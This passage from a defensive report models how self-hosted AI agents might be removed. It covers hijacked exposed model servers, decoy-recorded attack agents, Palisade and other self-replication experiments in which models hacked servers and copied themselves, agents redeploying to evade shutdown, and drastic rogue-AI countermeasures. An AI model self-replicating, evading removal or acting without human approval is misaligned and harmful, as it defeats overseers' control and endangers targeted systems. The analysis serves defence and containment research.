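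The cloud share is encouraging for defenders because the hosting providers of these roughly 56,000 servers know their customers and can contact or disconnect them. For a server in somebody's home, an internet provider would have to persuade the customer to change a setting. SentinelOne also found that the always-on servers behaved more like cloud services than home computers. The servers most useful to an attacker may therefore be easier to deal with than the total suggests, although this is an inference.

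Most exposed servers can't run the largest models. The most common model size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, found on 26% of servers, and 72% of the model files used a format that stores each parameter in about half a byte. A model of that size in that format takes up 4 to 7 gigabytes. An agent that depends on these servers would be much less capable than one with a stolen key for a leading commercial model.

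Exposed gateways are an exception. A gateway is a program that passes an organisation's requests to the AI companies it pays, so an outsider who finds one open can use those companies' commercial models. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* warns that an attacker who breaks into a gateway may steal the organisation's keys for every connected AI company. This makes an exposed gateway more dangerous than an open server running a published model, but each AI company could at least revoke its own key, and a published model has no key to revoke.

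### What decoy servers have recorded

Several companies besides Pillar Security have run decoy model servers. GreyNoise ran a set, according to SecurityWeek. Lenhard's company, Vectoral, which develops fraud detection for AI services, started its own in late October 2026. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) describes a malicious agent that Symantec's decoys recorded.

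| Company running the decoys | Period | Traffic recorded |
|---|---|---|
| GreyNoise | October 2025–January 2026 | More than 91,000 sessions |
| Pillar Security | December 2025–January 2026 | 35,000 sessions |
| Symantec | Until October 2026 | More than 127,000 requests |
| Vectoral | Four weeks from late October 2026 | 426,832 requests |

These figures can't show whether misuse is growing, because the companies used different decoys and some counted sessions while others counted requests. Much of the traffic also isn't misuse of a model. In GreyNoise's data, 80,469 sessions came from one 11-day campaign that probed for badly configured endpoints, and GreyNoise believed security researchers or bug hunters were behind another campaign.

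Lenhard gives the clearest breakdown of requests, using 14 decoy servers. The first malicious request arrived within five hours, but about three quarters of all requests only checked which models or software the server was running. Only about 6% of the 11,312 addresses ever requested output from a model. Unauthorised use made up 5.8% of requests, or about 63 a day per decoy. That category includes tests, such as one visitor's 6,408 requests to solve the same multiplication problem. Attackers find open servers quickly, but most don't seem to use them.

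A few visitors used decoys for longer and more serious work. The hacking tool that Clark described ran for about eight and a half hours from 12 June 2026, then six and a half more over three sessions on 14 June. Its developer was still adding features during the sessions. The tool attacked only practice systems on private networks, and Clark could not rule out a legitimate purpose for it, but did rule one out for using the server. Clark noted that the owner of a real server would have seen only higher computing use and an open connection.

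Zenity, an AI security company, caught three other operators between March and May 2026. One sent instructions for an agent to target a real French auction site and take at least 2,000 steps without asking permission, but Zenity's system blocked the attempt. Another supplied 150 hacking tools but no target, and the third sent little more than test messages. Zenity found that VirusTotal, a service that combines many blocklists, had not marked any of the three source addresses as malicious. A server owner who relied on such lists would probably have let all three in.

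### The agent that looked for models to borrow

The agent in Symantec's records was more ambitious. In the summer of 2026, its operators sent their complete working instructions to a decoy, apparently believing that a real model would carry them out. They wanted the model to look for new targets, break into them, steal data and install cryptocurrency-mining programs, for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The instructions described about 74 tools for this work. Symantec published its findings on 21 October.

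The operators had at least two reasons to hijack someone else's model: the owner pays for the computing, and AI companies have no account in the operators' name to ban (Markovic, 2026, *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*). The agent searched for unprotected servers, gateways to paid accounts and forgotten test systems. Most of these accept requests in the same format, so one scanning program could find all three kinds.

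The decoy did not run any of the agent's tools, so these records show what the operators intended but not how well the agent worked. A request the next day, from a different address, contained a script for installing a cryptocurrency miner. Symantec's researchers said none of the techniques were new, but combining them in one agent reduced the skill an attacker would need. The records also don't show how many real servers the agent had used before it reached the decoy, or for how long.

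If each step took ten seconds, such an agent would need about eleven and a half days of server access to reach its limit of 100,000 steps. Few exposed servers are likely to stay reachable for that long without interruption, so the agent would need replacements. The roughly 5,000 highly capable servers with 87% uptime would provide more than enough.

### One company or thousands of owners

Phishing on a hacked website and the use of an exposed model server both rely on a machine whose owner probably doesn't know it is being misused. Stopping either requires reaching the owner or the hosting provider, whereas a single AI company can shut off a misused account or stolen key on its own.

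Vasek and Moore's malware experiment suggests roughly how much notices could reduce the number of exposed servers. If the owners of the 23,000 persistent model servers responded at the same rates, 62% with a detailed notice and 45% without, about 8,700 servers would still be open after 16 days with notices and 12,700 without. This is only an illustration, since no published experiment seems to have tested notices to these owners. They may feel less urgency than the owner of a website that infects its visitors, because their servers still work normally. But the fix is simpler, because they only have to restore a setting or add a password.

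Even a successful cleanup might not stop a particular agent, which needs only one working server. Removing a phishing page breaks every link to it, but an agent can send its next request to another server. In this respect an exposed server is more like a fast-flux relay than a hacked website. The agent loses little when a model server closes, because its instructions, its results so far and the program that carries out the model's decisions are usually on a machine the operator controls.

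Defenders can learn much more from an exposed server than from a relay. Zenity explains that the server keeps no memory between requests, so the attacker has to send the agent's full instructions each time. An owner who recorded incoming requests could learn what the agent was trying to do, which tools it had and sometimes whom it was about to attack. In one of Zenity's cases, the requests also contained a username that led to the probable operator. Owners should save these records before closing the server and warn any target named in them.

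The records also include the addresses the requests came from. Sysdig's visitor used four home internet addresses in India, three of them from a provider in Hyderabad. Police could ask the providers which customers had those addresses at the time. If one of them belonged to the machine running the agent's program rather than a relay, disconnecting that machine would stop the agent more effectively than closing any number of borrowed servers.

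## Whether removal can outpace copying

Taking down a phishing site an hour sooner means fewer people lose their passwords, even if other sites stay up. But if a self-hosted AI agent can copy itself, removing most of the copies reduces the harm only for a while, because any that remain can make more. Defenders therefore have to find and disable them all.

Defenders have never needed to remove every phishing site, and they have rarely managed to clean every machine in a botnet. Nearly a million machines still carried Conficker after six years of cleanup. No records show how long it would take to remove every copy of an AI agent, so the two calculations below use the curve that Moore and Clayton fitted to phishing uptimes in 2007. They are illustrations, not forecasts, and they assume that companies would remove AI agents as quickly as they removed phishing sites then.

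### A hundred copies that do not reproduce

Suppose an operator starts 100 copies of an agent on separate machines, defenders report them all at the same time, and none of the copies replicate. If removals followed the 2007 curve, about 45 copies would still be running after a day and 7 or 8 after a week.

If the removals are independent, the chance that all 100 copies are gone is the chance that one copy is gone, raised to the power of 100. Let F(t) be the chance that defenders have removed a given copy within t hours. An even chance of having removed them all requires

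F(t)^100 = 0.5, so F(t) = 0.5^(1/100) ≈ 0.9931.

On the standard bell curve, 99.31% of values lie below z ≈ 2.46. Converting this back into hours gives

t = e^(3.011 + 1.467 × 2.46) ≈ 750 hours, or about 31 days.

A 95% chance would take about 105 days. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of copies.

| Copies at the start | Expected number left after a week | Time until an even chance that all are gone |
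|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 20 hours |
| 10 | 0.7 | 8 days |
| 100 | 7.5 | 31 days |
| 1,000 | 75 | 92 days |

Even ten copies would probably take about a week to clear, although defenders would remove the typical copy within a day. The job is finished only when the last copy is removed, and with more copies, at least one is more likely to be hosted by a very slow provider.

### Copies that make more copies

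Now suppose that each copy makes new ones at a steady rate for as long as it runs. The average number of successors per copy is then

average successors = copying rate × mean lifetime.

The population of copies can grow if each copy produces more than one successor on average; otherwise it eventually dies out. The formula for this average divides a copy's mean lifetime by the time it takes to make a new copy. With a mean lifetime of about 60 hours and one new copy every 40 hours, each copy produces about 1.5 successors. Using the median lifetime of about 20 hours would give only half a successor per copy, wrongly suggesting that defenders are safely ahead.

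The mean matters because a few long-lived copies do most of the copying. A copy that runs for 400 hours makes ten others on average, which makes up for many that defenders remove early. In this example, the population could still grow even though about 54% of copies would make no others.

Growth is possible but not certain, because defenders might happen to remove the first few copies quickly. If L is a copy's lifetime in hours, the chance q that everything descended from a single copy eventually dies out is the smallest solution of

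q = average of e^(−(1 − q) × L/40).

Under these assumptions, the chance q that a single copy's line dies out is about 86% for the 2007 curve. With ten copies at the start, the chance that all ten lines die out falls to 0.86^10, or about 22%. If any line survives, the population doubles about every eight days in the long run.

In the same model, speeding up the slowest removals limits copying more than speeding up the fastest. If defenders could make the faster half of removals instantaneous, the mean lifetime would fall only from 60 hours to 55, and each copy would still have about 1.4 successors. If they instead removed every copy within five days, the mean would fall to about 37 hours and the number of successors to 0.93, which would stop the growth. This would affect only the slowest 11% of removals. Against agents that copy themselves, defenders should therefore worry more about slow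 hosting providers than about the median removal time.

### How the assumptions could fail

Both examples treat removals as independent. In practice, copies might share a payment card, a cloud account or a coordinating server, so defenders who found one copy could then find others. Removing a hundred copies that run under five accounts might be little harder than removing five copies. Links between removals can also help the agent. If every copy is reported to the same overworked abuse desk, a large outbreak would slow all the removals.

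The copying rate would probably change too. It should fall as an agent runs out of easy targets or affordable accelerators, so the eight-day doubling could not continue for long. But it could rise for a time if the agent gained money or better tools.

The model also leaves out learning. Registrars removed rock-phish domains faster once they recognised them, and hosting providers might improve in the same way. But the Avalanche gang learned which registrars were slow and moved to them. An agent, or its operator, could place new copies wherever earlier ones had lasted longest. The mean lifetime would then rise even if no hosting provider became slower.

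The most doubtful assumption may be that a copy's lifetime starts when someone reports it. The 2007 uptimes are measured that way, but an agent can copy itself before anyone notices it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* cites a 2024 estimate by the security company Mandiant that organisations take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. Adding 10 days to every lifetime would raise the mean to about 300 hours and the number of successors to 7.5. Faster takedowns would then make little difference unless defenders also found the copies sooner.

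### How fast worm containment had to be

Researchers faced a faster version of this problem after July 2001, when the Code-Red worm infected almost 360,000 machines in fourteen hours. Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, a study published in 2003, simulated how quickly defenders would have to react to contain such a worm. (The lead author is David Moore, not the phishing researcher Tyler Moore.)

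Their simulated worm tried ten random internet addresses a second. There are 2^32 possible addresses, and 360,000 of them belonged to vulnerable machines, so early in an outbreak an infected machine would need on average

2^32 / (10 × 360,000) ≈ 1,190 seconds, or about 20 minutes,

to find another victim.

The researchers compared two defences. With address blocking, every network receives the address of each infected machine and blocks its traffic. With content filtering, networks block any traffic containing the worm's code, whatever its source. They counted a defence as fully effective if it kept infections to 1% of vulnerable machines after 24 hours in at least 95% of simulated outbreaks.

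Address blocking met that standard only when defenders reacted in under 20 minutes, the time an infected machine took to find a victim. The threshold is the same as in the copying example, since a machine blocked sooner infects fewer than one other on average. With content filtering, defenders had about two hours, because one update stopped every copy at once. Faster worms left much less time. To keep a worm that tried 100 addresses a second from infecting more than 10% of machines, defenders had to react within 3 minutes with address blocking or 18 minutes with filtering.

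These simulations assumed that every network took part. Moore and colleagues also dropped that assumption and gave defenders two hours to start filtering. With 75% of customer networks filtering, Code-Red still reached more than a quarter of the vulnerable machines. Filtering by the 40 largest internet providers kept it below 5%, because most traffic crosses their networks. The faster worm still reached at least 18% when the 100 largest providers filtered, because it spread through the 0.3% of routes between networks that they did not cover.

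An AI agent would copy itself far more slowly than Code-Red, so defenders might have hours or days instead of minutes. This estimate and the rest of the comparison are inferences. Disconnecting an agent's machines one by one resembles address blocking, which requires a faster response than content filtering. To get the extra time that content filtering allows, defenders would need to recognise something that all the copies share and send it to many hosting providers at once.

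Uncooperative hosts would hurt removal in the same way. In the 40-hour example, suppose one copy in a hundred reached a host that left it running for a year. The median lifetime would barely change, but the mean would rise to about 147 hours and the number of successors to about 3.7. A single uncooperative host could therefore offset fast removal by many others, as long as the surviving copies kept finding new machines.

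### Self-replication experiments

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 32 AI systems could set up separate, working copies of themselves on another machine. Each system had ten attempts, and eleven systems succeeded at least once. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. The agents already had access to the target machine, so the experiment did not test whether they could break in.

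The May 2026 experiments in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, by Palisade Research, required an agent to break into a vulnerable server, transfer a model's weights and supporting software to it, and start a copy that answered requests. The Qwen models, which are openly published, copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models run only on their companies' systems and could not copy themselves, so the researchers had them install the largest Qwen model instead.

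| Model running the agent | Hardware for the model | Attempts, excluding refusals | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Two H100 accelerators | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | One A100 accelerator | 25 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | One A100 accelerator | 31 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | One A100 accelerator | 48 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Anthropic's systems | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Anthropic's systems | 36 | 81% |
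| GPT-5 (August 2025) | OpenAI's systems | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | OpenAI's systems | 36 | 33% |

The number before the "B" in the Qwen names is the model's size in billions of parameters. The smallest Qwen model did best, but the samples are small and the models used different agent software, so its 14-point lead over the largest could be due to chance. The improvement between generations is clearer. Opus went from 6% to 81% in nine months, which suggests that models released since then would do even better.

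Refusals lowered the overall success rates. The largest Qwen model refused in 77 of 124 attempts, so only 7% of all its attempts produced a copy. Defenders can't rely on refusals, because they were inconsistent and anyone can retrain a published model to refuse less.

Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes. In the most realistic test, the researchers gave one instruction to an agent running Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, and successive copies spread to machines in Finland and then India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes with no human help, and then the researchers ended the experiment. But successful chains were uncommon. In a separate test with the largest Qwen model, copies produced a working successor in only 9% of attempts at the second step and 6% at the third.

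The targets were also much weaker than most real servers. The researchers built each one with a single, easily exploited flaw and no firewall or intrusion detection. The vulnerable websites stored login details for the whole machine, which real websites rarely do. The agent didn't have to find a target, and the machine it attacked already had suitable accelerators. The researchers think finding exposed servers with accelerators is probably the main obstacle to this kind of copying outside the laboratory.

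Under the copying formula, a copy with a mean lifetime of 60 hours needs one successful attempt in that time to replace itself. At the 33% success rate of Qwen3.6-27B, it would have to find a suitable target about every 20 hours. If only 1% of attempts succeeded against better-protected servers, it would need 100 targets in 60 hours, too many to attempt one after another if each took an hour. The laboratory results therefore suggest that finding and breaking into targets limits such agents more than the copying itself does, and they do not imply that the agents could spread on today's internet.

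Palisade's researchers also noted that defenders could in principle detect copying from large file transfers, scanning and sudden accelerator use, though much of this also looks like ordinary AI work. The agents moved the files in several ways and set up their copies differently, which would make a common signature harder to find. The files were still hard to miss because of their size, about 119 gigabytes for the largest Qwen model.

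Another experiment comes closer to testing how agents react to removal. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, instructed agents to keep a service running on a group of machines while an automatic process kept shutting down its instances. Of 21 model configurations, 18 started at least one extra instance in some attempts. Most of them only restarted the service where the process would shut it down again. Seven configurations sometimes set up a separate deployment that the process did not shut down, and the most successful, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so in 70% of attempts.

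These agents had instructions to keep the service available and permission to start new instances. They also stayed within one system, whose administrator could have deleted everything. Even so, the result shows that some models respond to partial removal by moving. A defender who disconnects one machine at a time could trigger that response, and would do better to identify the copies first and disconnect them together.

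All of these experiments measured what agents can do when instructed. Palisade's researchers report that the UK's AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations by December 2025. That is reassuring about agents without an operator, but a person can still instruct an agent to spread.

### Whether model size slows copying

METR, an evaluation group, argued in a 2024 analysis that no decisive barrier would keep rogue agents from replicating on a large scale. It thought they could earn enough money to acquire accelerators and would be hard to shut down if they spread over many hidden sites. Others object that the most capable models are too large to spread easily. Palisade's researchers accept part of this objection for rogue agents that run on a leading model.

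A hundred copies of a trillion-parameter model would need at least 2,500 accelerators, which would cost about $3.7 million a month at $2 an hour each. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B runs on one A100, which rents for $1–2 an hour, so a hundred copies would cost roughly $73,000 to $146,000 a month. A single copy that lasted the average 60 hours would cost $60 to $120.

Copying the weights is a smaller problem, since even the trillion-parameter model takes only a few hours, well under the 40 hours in the example. Finding enough connected accelerators to run it would probably take much longer, and a cloud company would be more likely to question a customer who wanted them.

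METR's conclusion therefore seems more plausible for small models, and the objection about size more plausible for the largest ones. The remaining disagreement is whether a model small enough to spread could also earn money, find targets and avoid detection. Small models are improving, so size offers defenders less protection each year. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B never made a working copy, while its successor of the same size succeeded in 13% of attempts. Models with fewer than about 40 billion parameters can also run on high-end consumer graphics cards, which are far more common than data-centre accelerators.

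### If ordinary removal fails

Gruetzemacher proposes three classes of response to an AI system operating outside anyone's control. The table lists the measures he suggests against a system that actively resists. Officials would need higher authority for each step and would keep every measure in place until they had confirmed the threat was gone.

| Class | Measures | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI systems against the rogue one | At most, disruption of about one data centre |
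| 1 | Dividing or shutting down networks, cutting off computing power, coordinating with other countries | Serious disruption of infrastructure that society relies on |
| 2 | Shutting down power and industrial production | Catastrophic, with billions of people likely to face disruption to medical care, food and water |

He describes two situations that match the calculations above. In the first, a "self-exfiltration window", a capable system has just escaped but has not yet set up backup copies and still depends on machines that responders can identify. This resembles the single copy that would probably die out. In the second, a swarm of less capable agents runs across cloud servers and personal devices and is hard to eradicate as a whole.

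Gruetzemacher expects few cases to fall between shutting down one data centre and a much wider shutdown, because an agent that has spread beyond one facility has probably spread to many. Phishing defenders handle intermediate cases every day by removing sites from hundreds of hosting providers without shutting down a network. Coordinated takedowns could probably handle such cases for AI agents too, and should come before Class 1 measures, although this is an inference from the phishing records.

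Severe measures could also fail to end the threat. Class 1 assumes that authorities can reach the infrastructure an agent depends on, but the agent might have spread to consumer devices. It could also leave dormant copies that restart when the measures end. Gruetzemacher suggests that replacing the affected computers and network equipment would give nearly complete confidence that the threat was over, but he doubts that anyone would accept the cost unless the damage was already close to existential.

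Vermeer's RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025) examines the most drastic options for countering a rogue AI that has spread around the world and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. It covers three responses that a country could in principle carry out quickly and alone: a global internet shutdown, an electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, and specialised AI systems built to fight the rogue one. According to a summary in Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI* (2025), none is a reliable solution and all risk catastrophic collateral damage.

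Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* explains that people might consider shutting down the internet because commercial models already run across multiple data centres and a rogue system could copy itself to any servers it could access. But the internet cannot be shut down from one place. Moore and colleagues counted 11,582 separately run networks in 2001, and there are several times as many now. Gruetzemacher notes that responders could disrupt an agent without a complete shutdown, but expects that the agent would probably keep spreading. Copies could also keep running on disconnected machines. A shutdown would interrupt payments, deliveries and hospital systems, and cut off the channels that defenders use to share addresses and send abuse notices.

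An electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics and power grids over a wide area. In 1962, an American nuclear test about 400 kilometres above the Pacific put out streetlights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away, and damaged satellites. To reach copies on several continents, a government would have to set off explosions above other countries, which could mistake them for the start of a nuclear war. The pulse would damage machines at hospitals and water companies as well as the agent's, and copies on shielded equipment could survive it.

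Countermeasure AI would do less immediate physical damage. Vermeer's proposals include a "hunter/killer" system that finds and deletes the rogue AI, and "digital vermin", programs that spread rapidly and compete with it for computing power. Gruetzemacher notes that a hunter would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target, so defenders could create a second system they cannot control. The vermin would also take computing power from legitimate users, and Vermeer is unsure whether they could compete effectively. Gruetzemacher thinks both would be more useful for removing a rogue AI after other measures had contained it, because neither immediately cuts off its hardware.

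Governments would also have to choose between these options quickly and with incomplete information. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which participants, acting as senior US national security officials, had to work out what a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents meant for national security and recommend a response to the president. In a real attack, officials would need to know how many copies were running and which companies hosted them before they could judge whether ordinary takedowns might still work.

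## Which supplies can be cut

Defenders who can't find every copy of an agent may still be able to cut off a supply all the copies need. A supply is a choke point if many harmful operations need it and few parties control it. Around 2010, researchers looked for choke points in the spam email business and found one that spam filters and takedowns did not affect.

### How researchers find a choke point

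The method is to list every supply an operation needs, count who provides each one, and estimate how long the operation would take to replace a lost provider. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues applied it in *Click Trajectories* (2011) to spam that advertised medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. They collected nearly a billion links from spam between August and October 2010, visited the sites, and placed more than 100 orders. The card payments showed which bank each merchant used.

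One of these orders shows how many companies a sale involved. On 27 October 2010, a botnet sent an email advertising Viagra, with a link that used a domain name from a Russian registrar. A machine in China answered lookups for the name, and a machine in Brazil delivered the shop's page. The payment page came from Turkey, the money went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and the pills arrived ten days later from Chennai in India.

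| Supply | Suppliers found in 2010 | Replacing a lost supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Domain names | One registrar had almost 40% of advertised domains | Minutes, at under $1 a name in bulk |
| Web servers | 100 IP addresses served over 80% of the spam | On demand, from $30 a month for bulletproof hosting |
| Goods | 13 suppliers shipped the test orders | Probably easy |
| Card payments | Three banks served over 95% of the advertised goods | Days or weeks for each new account |

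Web servers looked almost as concentrated as banks, but a spammer who lost a server could rent another the same day. Banks were harder to replace because few would knowingly take merchants who advertised through spam, and each new account required paperwork, checks and fees. Levchenko and colleagues concluded that payment was the best target.

The 95% figure is based on 76 orders with usable bank records, and on the assumption that every site run by the same business used the same bank. Further orders over the next four months supported the figure. Many merchants changed banks in that time, but the researchers found only one bank they had not already seen.

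### What happened when payment accounts closed

Owners of copied brands soon tested the idea. An owner would buy its own product from a spam-advertised site and send the evidence to the card network, such as Visa. The network identified the merchant's bank and threatened it with fines. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 sales programmes, the businesses that ran these sites and paid spammers a commission. Over two years, the researchers completed 429 test purchases through 30 banks.

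Of the accounts that went out of use after brand owners complained, nearly all did so within 30 days. The merchant also risked losing money, because banks commonly held back 10% of a high-risk merchant's revenue for three to six months, which in many cases came to more than $1 million. The table shows what happened on the researchers' next purchases after an account went out of use.

| Next purchases from the same programme | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
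|---|---|---|
| Paid through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Paid through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No payment succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints evidently drove merchants to other banks. The last row is much weaker evidence that complaints put anyone out of business, because its two figures are almost equal. The gap was wider among software sellers, where 6 of 16 failed after complaints and 8 of 44 failed without them, but chance could explain a difference that size.

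The sellers' messages are more convincing. In late November 2011, one affiliate programme selling software told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A participant in an underground forum later wrote that all such programmes had closed. McCoy and colleagues attribute the closures to a large software company that pursued every programme and each new account the programmes opened. Complaints against medicine sellers were less thorough, and most of those sellers survived.

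The surviving programmes adapted. Fourteen medicine programmes phoned customers to confirm orders, and some demanded identity documents, which made test purchases harder. These checks also drove away real customers, and one spammer reported that only about 10% of orders were being completed. Two software programmes stopped selling the products of the company that was complaining, so the company no longer had grounds to complain. By mid-2012, about 70% of medicine payments were falsely labelled as being for other types of goods, up from roughly 10% in 2010.

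Some sellers tried Bitcoin and PayPal, but by all accounts this failed. Their customers were used to paying by card and could shop elsewhere. Other criminal businesses did better with cryptocurrency. *Traveling the Silk Road* (Christin, 2012) recorded more than 24,400 items on a marketplace that took only Bitcoin. Ransomware gangs also rely on cryptocurrency, since their victims can't choose another seller. Card payments were therefore a choke point only for sellers who needed ordinary shoppers.

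DDoS-for-hire services were vulnerable too. *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals* (Park, 2016) found that action against the services' payment system could limit the operators and make accepting payments riskier.

### Why registrars made a weaker choke point

*On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (Liu, Levchenko and colleagues, 2011) measured the effects of two attempts to deny spammers domain names. For much of 2007 and 2008, a name ending in .cn cost one yuan, about 15 US cents. In December 2009, the Chinese registry began to require paper applications with a photocopy of the applicant's identification, according to eWeek's *Russian Spam Domains Increase After China Tightens Domain Registration Rules*. The lowest reported price rose to 69 yuan, about $10.

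Spammers almost immediately stopped registering .cn names. They used up the names they already had over about six weeks and then switched to Russia's .ru. The total volume of spam did not change.

The other attempt began in September 2010, when the registrar eNom agreed to act on reports from LegitScript, a company that checks online pharmacies. Liu and colleagues had a list of 1,223 spam-advertised pharmacy domains at eNom. The registrar suspended 825 of them, and owners moved another 151 to other registrars. But most of the suspensions came on 22 December, three months after the agreement, while an earlier study of one botnet found that spammers used a domain for less than six days on average.

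eNom had only 9% of the pharmacy domains in the sample. At other registrars, 47% of the domains also disappeared before they were due to expire, so eNom's customers would probably have lost some of theirs anyway.

Spam domains were still concentrated in 2023. Cybercrime Information Center's *Spam Activity in Domain Registrars* (2023) counted 204,615 spam domains at NameCheap between March and May, nearly three times as many as at any other registrar. That would make NameCheap a choke point only if its customers had trouble switching to another registrar. The campaign against pirated software succeeded because the brand owner followed sellers from bank to bank, whereas the Chinese rule covered only one domain ending.

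### Accelerators and the companies that rent them

No published study has traced the supplies of rogue AI deployments in this way, so applying the method to them is an inference. A self-hosted agent needs accelerators, and during an incident the companies best placed to cut them off are those that rent them out. Nvidia designs most of the accelerators used for large models, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced ones, but cutting off new chips wouldn't stop an agent that is already running. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have more than half of the cloud market, but many smaller companies and online marketplaces also rent out accelerators. An agent that needs one accelerator could easily find a replacement among these smaller suppliers, but an agent that needs 25 would find it harder.

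Cloud companies could check every customer's identity, as banks must. This would help them refuse people they had already banned and connect accounts belonging to the same person. *INFERMAL* linked registration restrictions to fewer malicious domains, which suggests that checks discourage abuse where they apply. The .cn case suggests that the abuse moves to suppliers that don't check. Suppliers also lose business when they check customers, as the medicine sellers discovered, and honest customers would have to hand over personal documents that could leak. A criminal with a convincing false identity or a front company might still pass.

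The US government has begun to require such checks for some advanced chips, mainly to limit China's access to them. Since 15 January 2026, it has reviewed applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the buyer must vet its own customers, including those who would use the chips remotely.

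### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It is meant to stop companies from getting around export restrictions by using chips in other countries' data centres, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Suppliers need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

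Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the threshold is equivalent to

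12,000,000 / (989 × 16) ≈ 760 H100s.

That many accelerators could hold about 30 copies of a trillion-parameter model and would cost around $1.1 million a month at $2 an hour each. Almost any rogue deployment would fall below the threshold. The rule also wouldn't cover a deployment whose operator had a front company in a country such as Canada.

The rule may still help indirectly, because data centres now have a reason to find out who is behind their largest customers. Data centres that already served such companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (Morales, 2026) reports that Nvidia has warned its customers that serving Chinese clients could expose them to lawsuits. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If that count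 is right, suppliers reacted within about two weeks of the rule taking effect.

Some chips reached China despite earlier restrictions. Quartz (2026) reported that the United States has required licences for sales to the foreign branches of Chinese companies since November 2023, but had to issue guidance confirming this in May 2026. The November 2023 rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China. At roughly 10 kilowatts for a server with eight chips, that would be about 1.2 million chips. Buyers seem to have moved to places with weaker rules, as the spammers who left .cn did.

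### Chips that need permission to run

A chip could instead be designed to work only with a valid licence. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed such accelerators, which Axios describes as needing an "operating license".

One possible design gives each chip a protected component with its own identity. An issuer sends the chip a digitally signed licence to run for a set period. The chip checks the signature and stops or slows down when the licence expires. To cut off a rogue agent, the issuer would stop renewing the licences of the chips the agent runs on. Gruetzemacher recommends similar hardware checks for autonomous systems because these checks depend on mathematical limits that even a very capable AI could not get around.

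Under such a system, defenders who identified an agent's chips at a random point in a 30-day licence would wait 15 days on average for the licence to expire. Daily licences would cut the average wait to 12 hours, but a day-long failure at the issuer could then stop every chip, including those in hospitals.

The issuer would also have to know which chips the agent was using, so defenders would still need to find the agent. A register of who holds every chip would make that easier, but it would reveal a lot about companies' work and give a government power to shut down its critics. Nvidia argued in August 2025 against building kill switches into chips, partly because hackers could exploit them. Anyone who stole the issuer's signing key could authorise any chip.

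According to Axios, versions of the technology already exist, but they would need protection against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and countries with access to advanced chips would need to coordinate. Chips sold without the mechanism would keep working for years. These problems make the proposal more useful for the largest future data centres than for stopping an agent that appears next month.

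### Removing weights from a model hub

A model hub is a website where developers publish weights for others to download. The hub's owner or the developer can delete a model within minutes, but this doesn't affect copies that people already have.

In April 2024, researchers at Microsoft published a model called WizardLM-2 and withdrew it within about a day because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. People who had already downloaded the weights uploaded them again, as the original licence allowed, and copies stayed available on Hugging Face, the hub where Microsoft had published them.

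In 2023, Meta had a legal basis for removing copies of its LLaMA models but had little more success. It had given the models only to approved researchers, but about a week after the release somebody shared the weights through BitTorrent, a system in which users download files from each other. Meta sent copyright notices to websites with copies, but BitTorrent had no central host to notify.

Deleting a model from a hub can still prevent some new deployments. Many programs download their weights from a hub when they start, so an agent that relies on this could not start a new copy until it found another source. An agent that carries its own copy of the weights would not be affected. Casual misusers might also give up if the model is no longer on the hub.

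A January 2025 US rule introduced export controls on the weights of some unpublished models, as Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) reported. In May 2025, the government said it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the control. The removal probably matters little for takedowns, because someone who stole weights would not have applied for an export licence.

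### How an agent would pay

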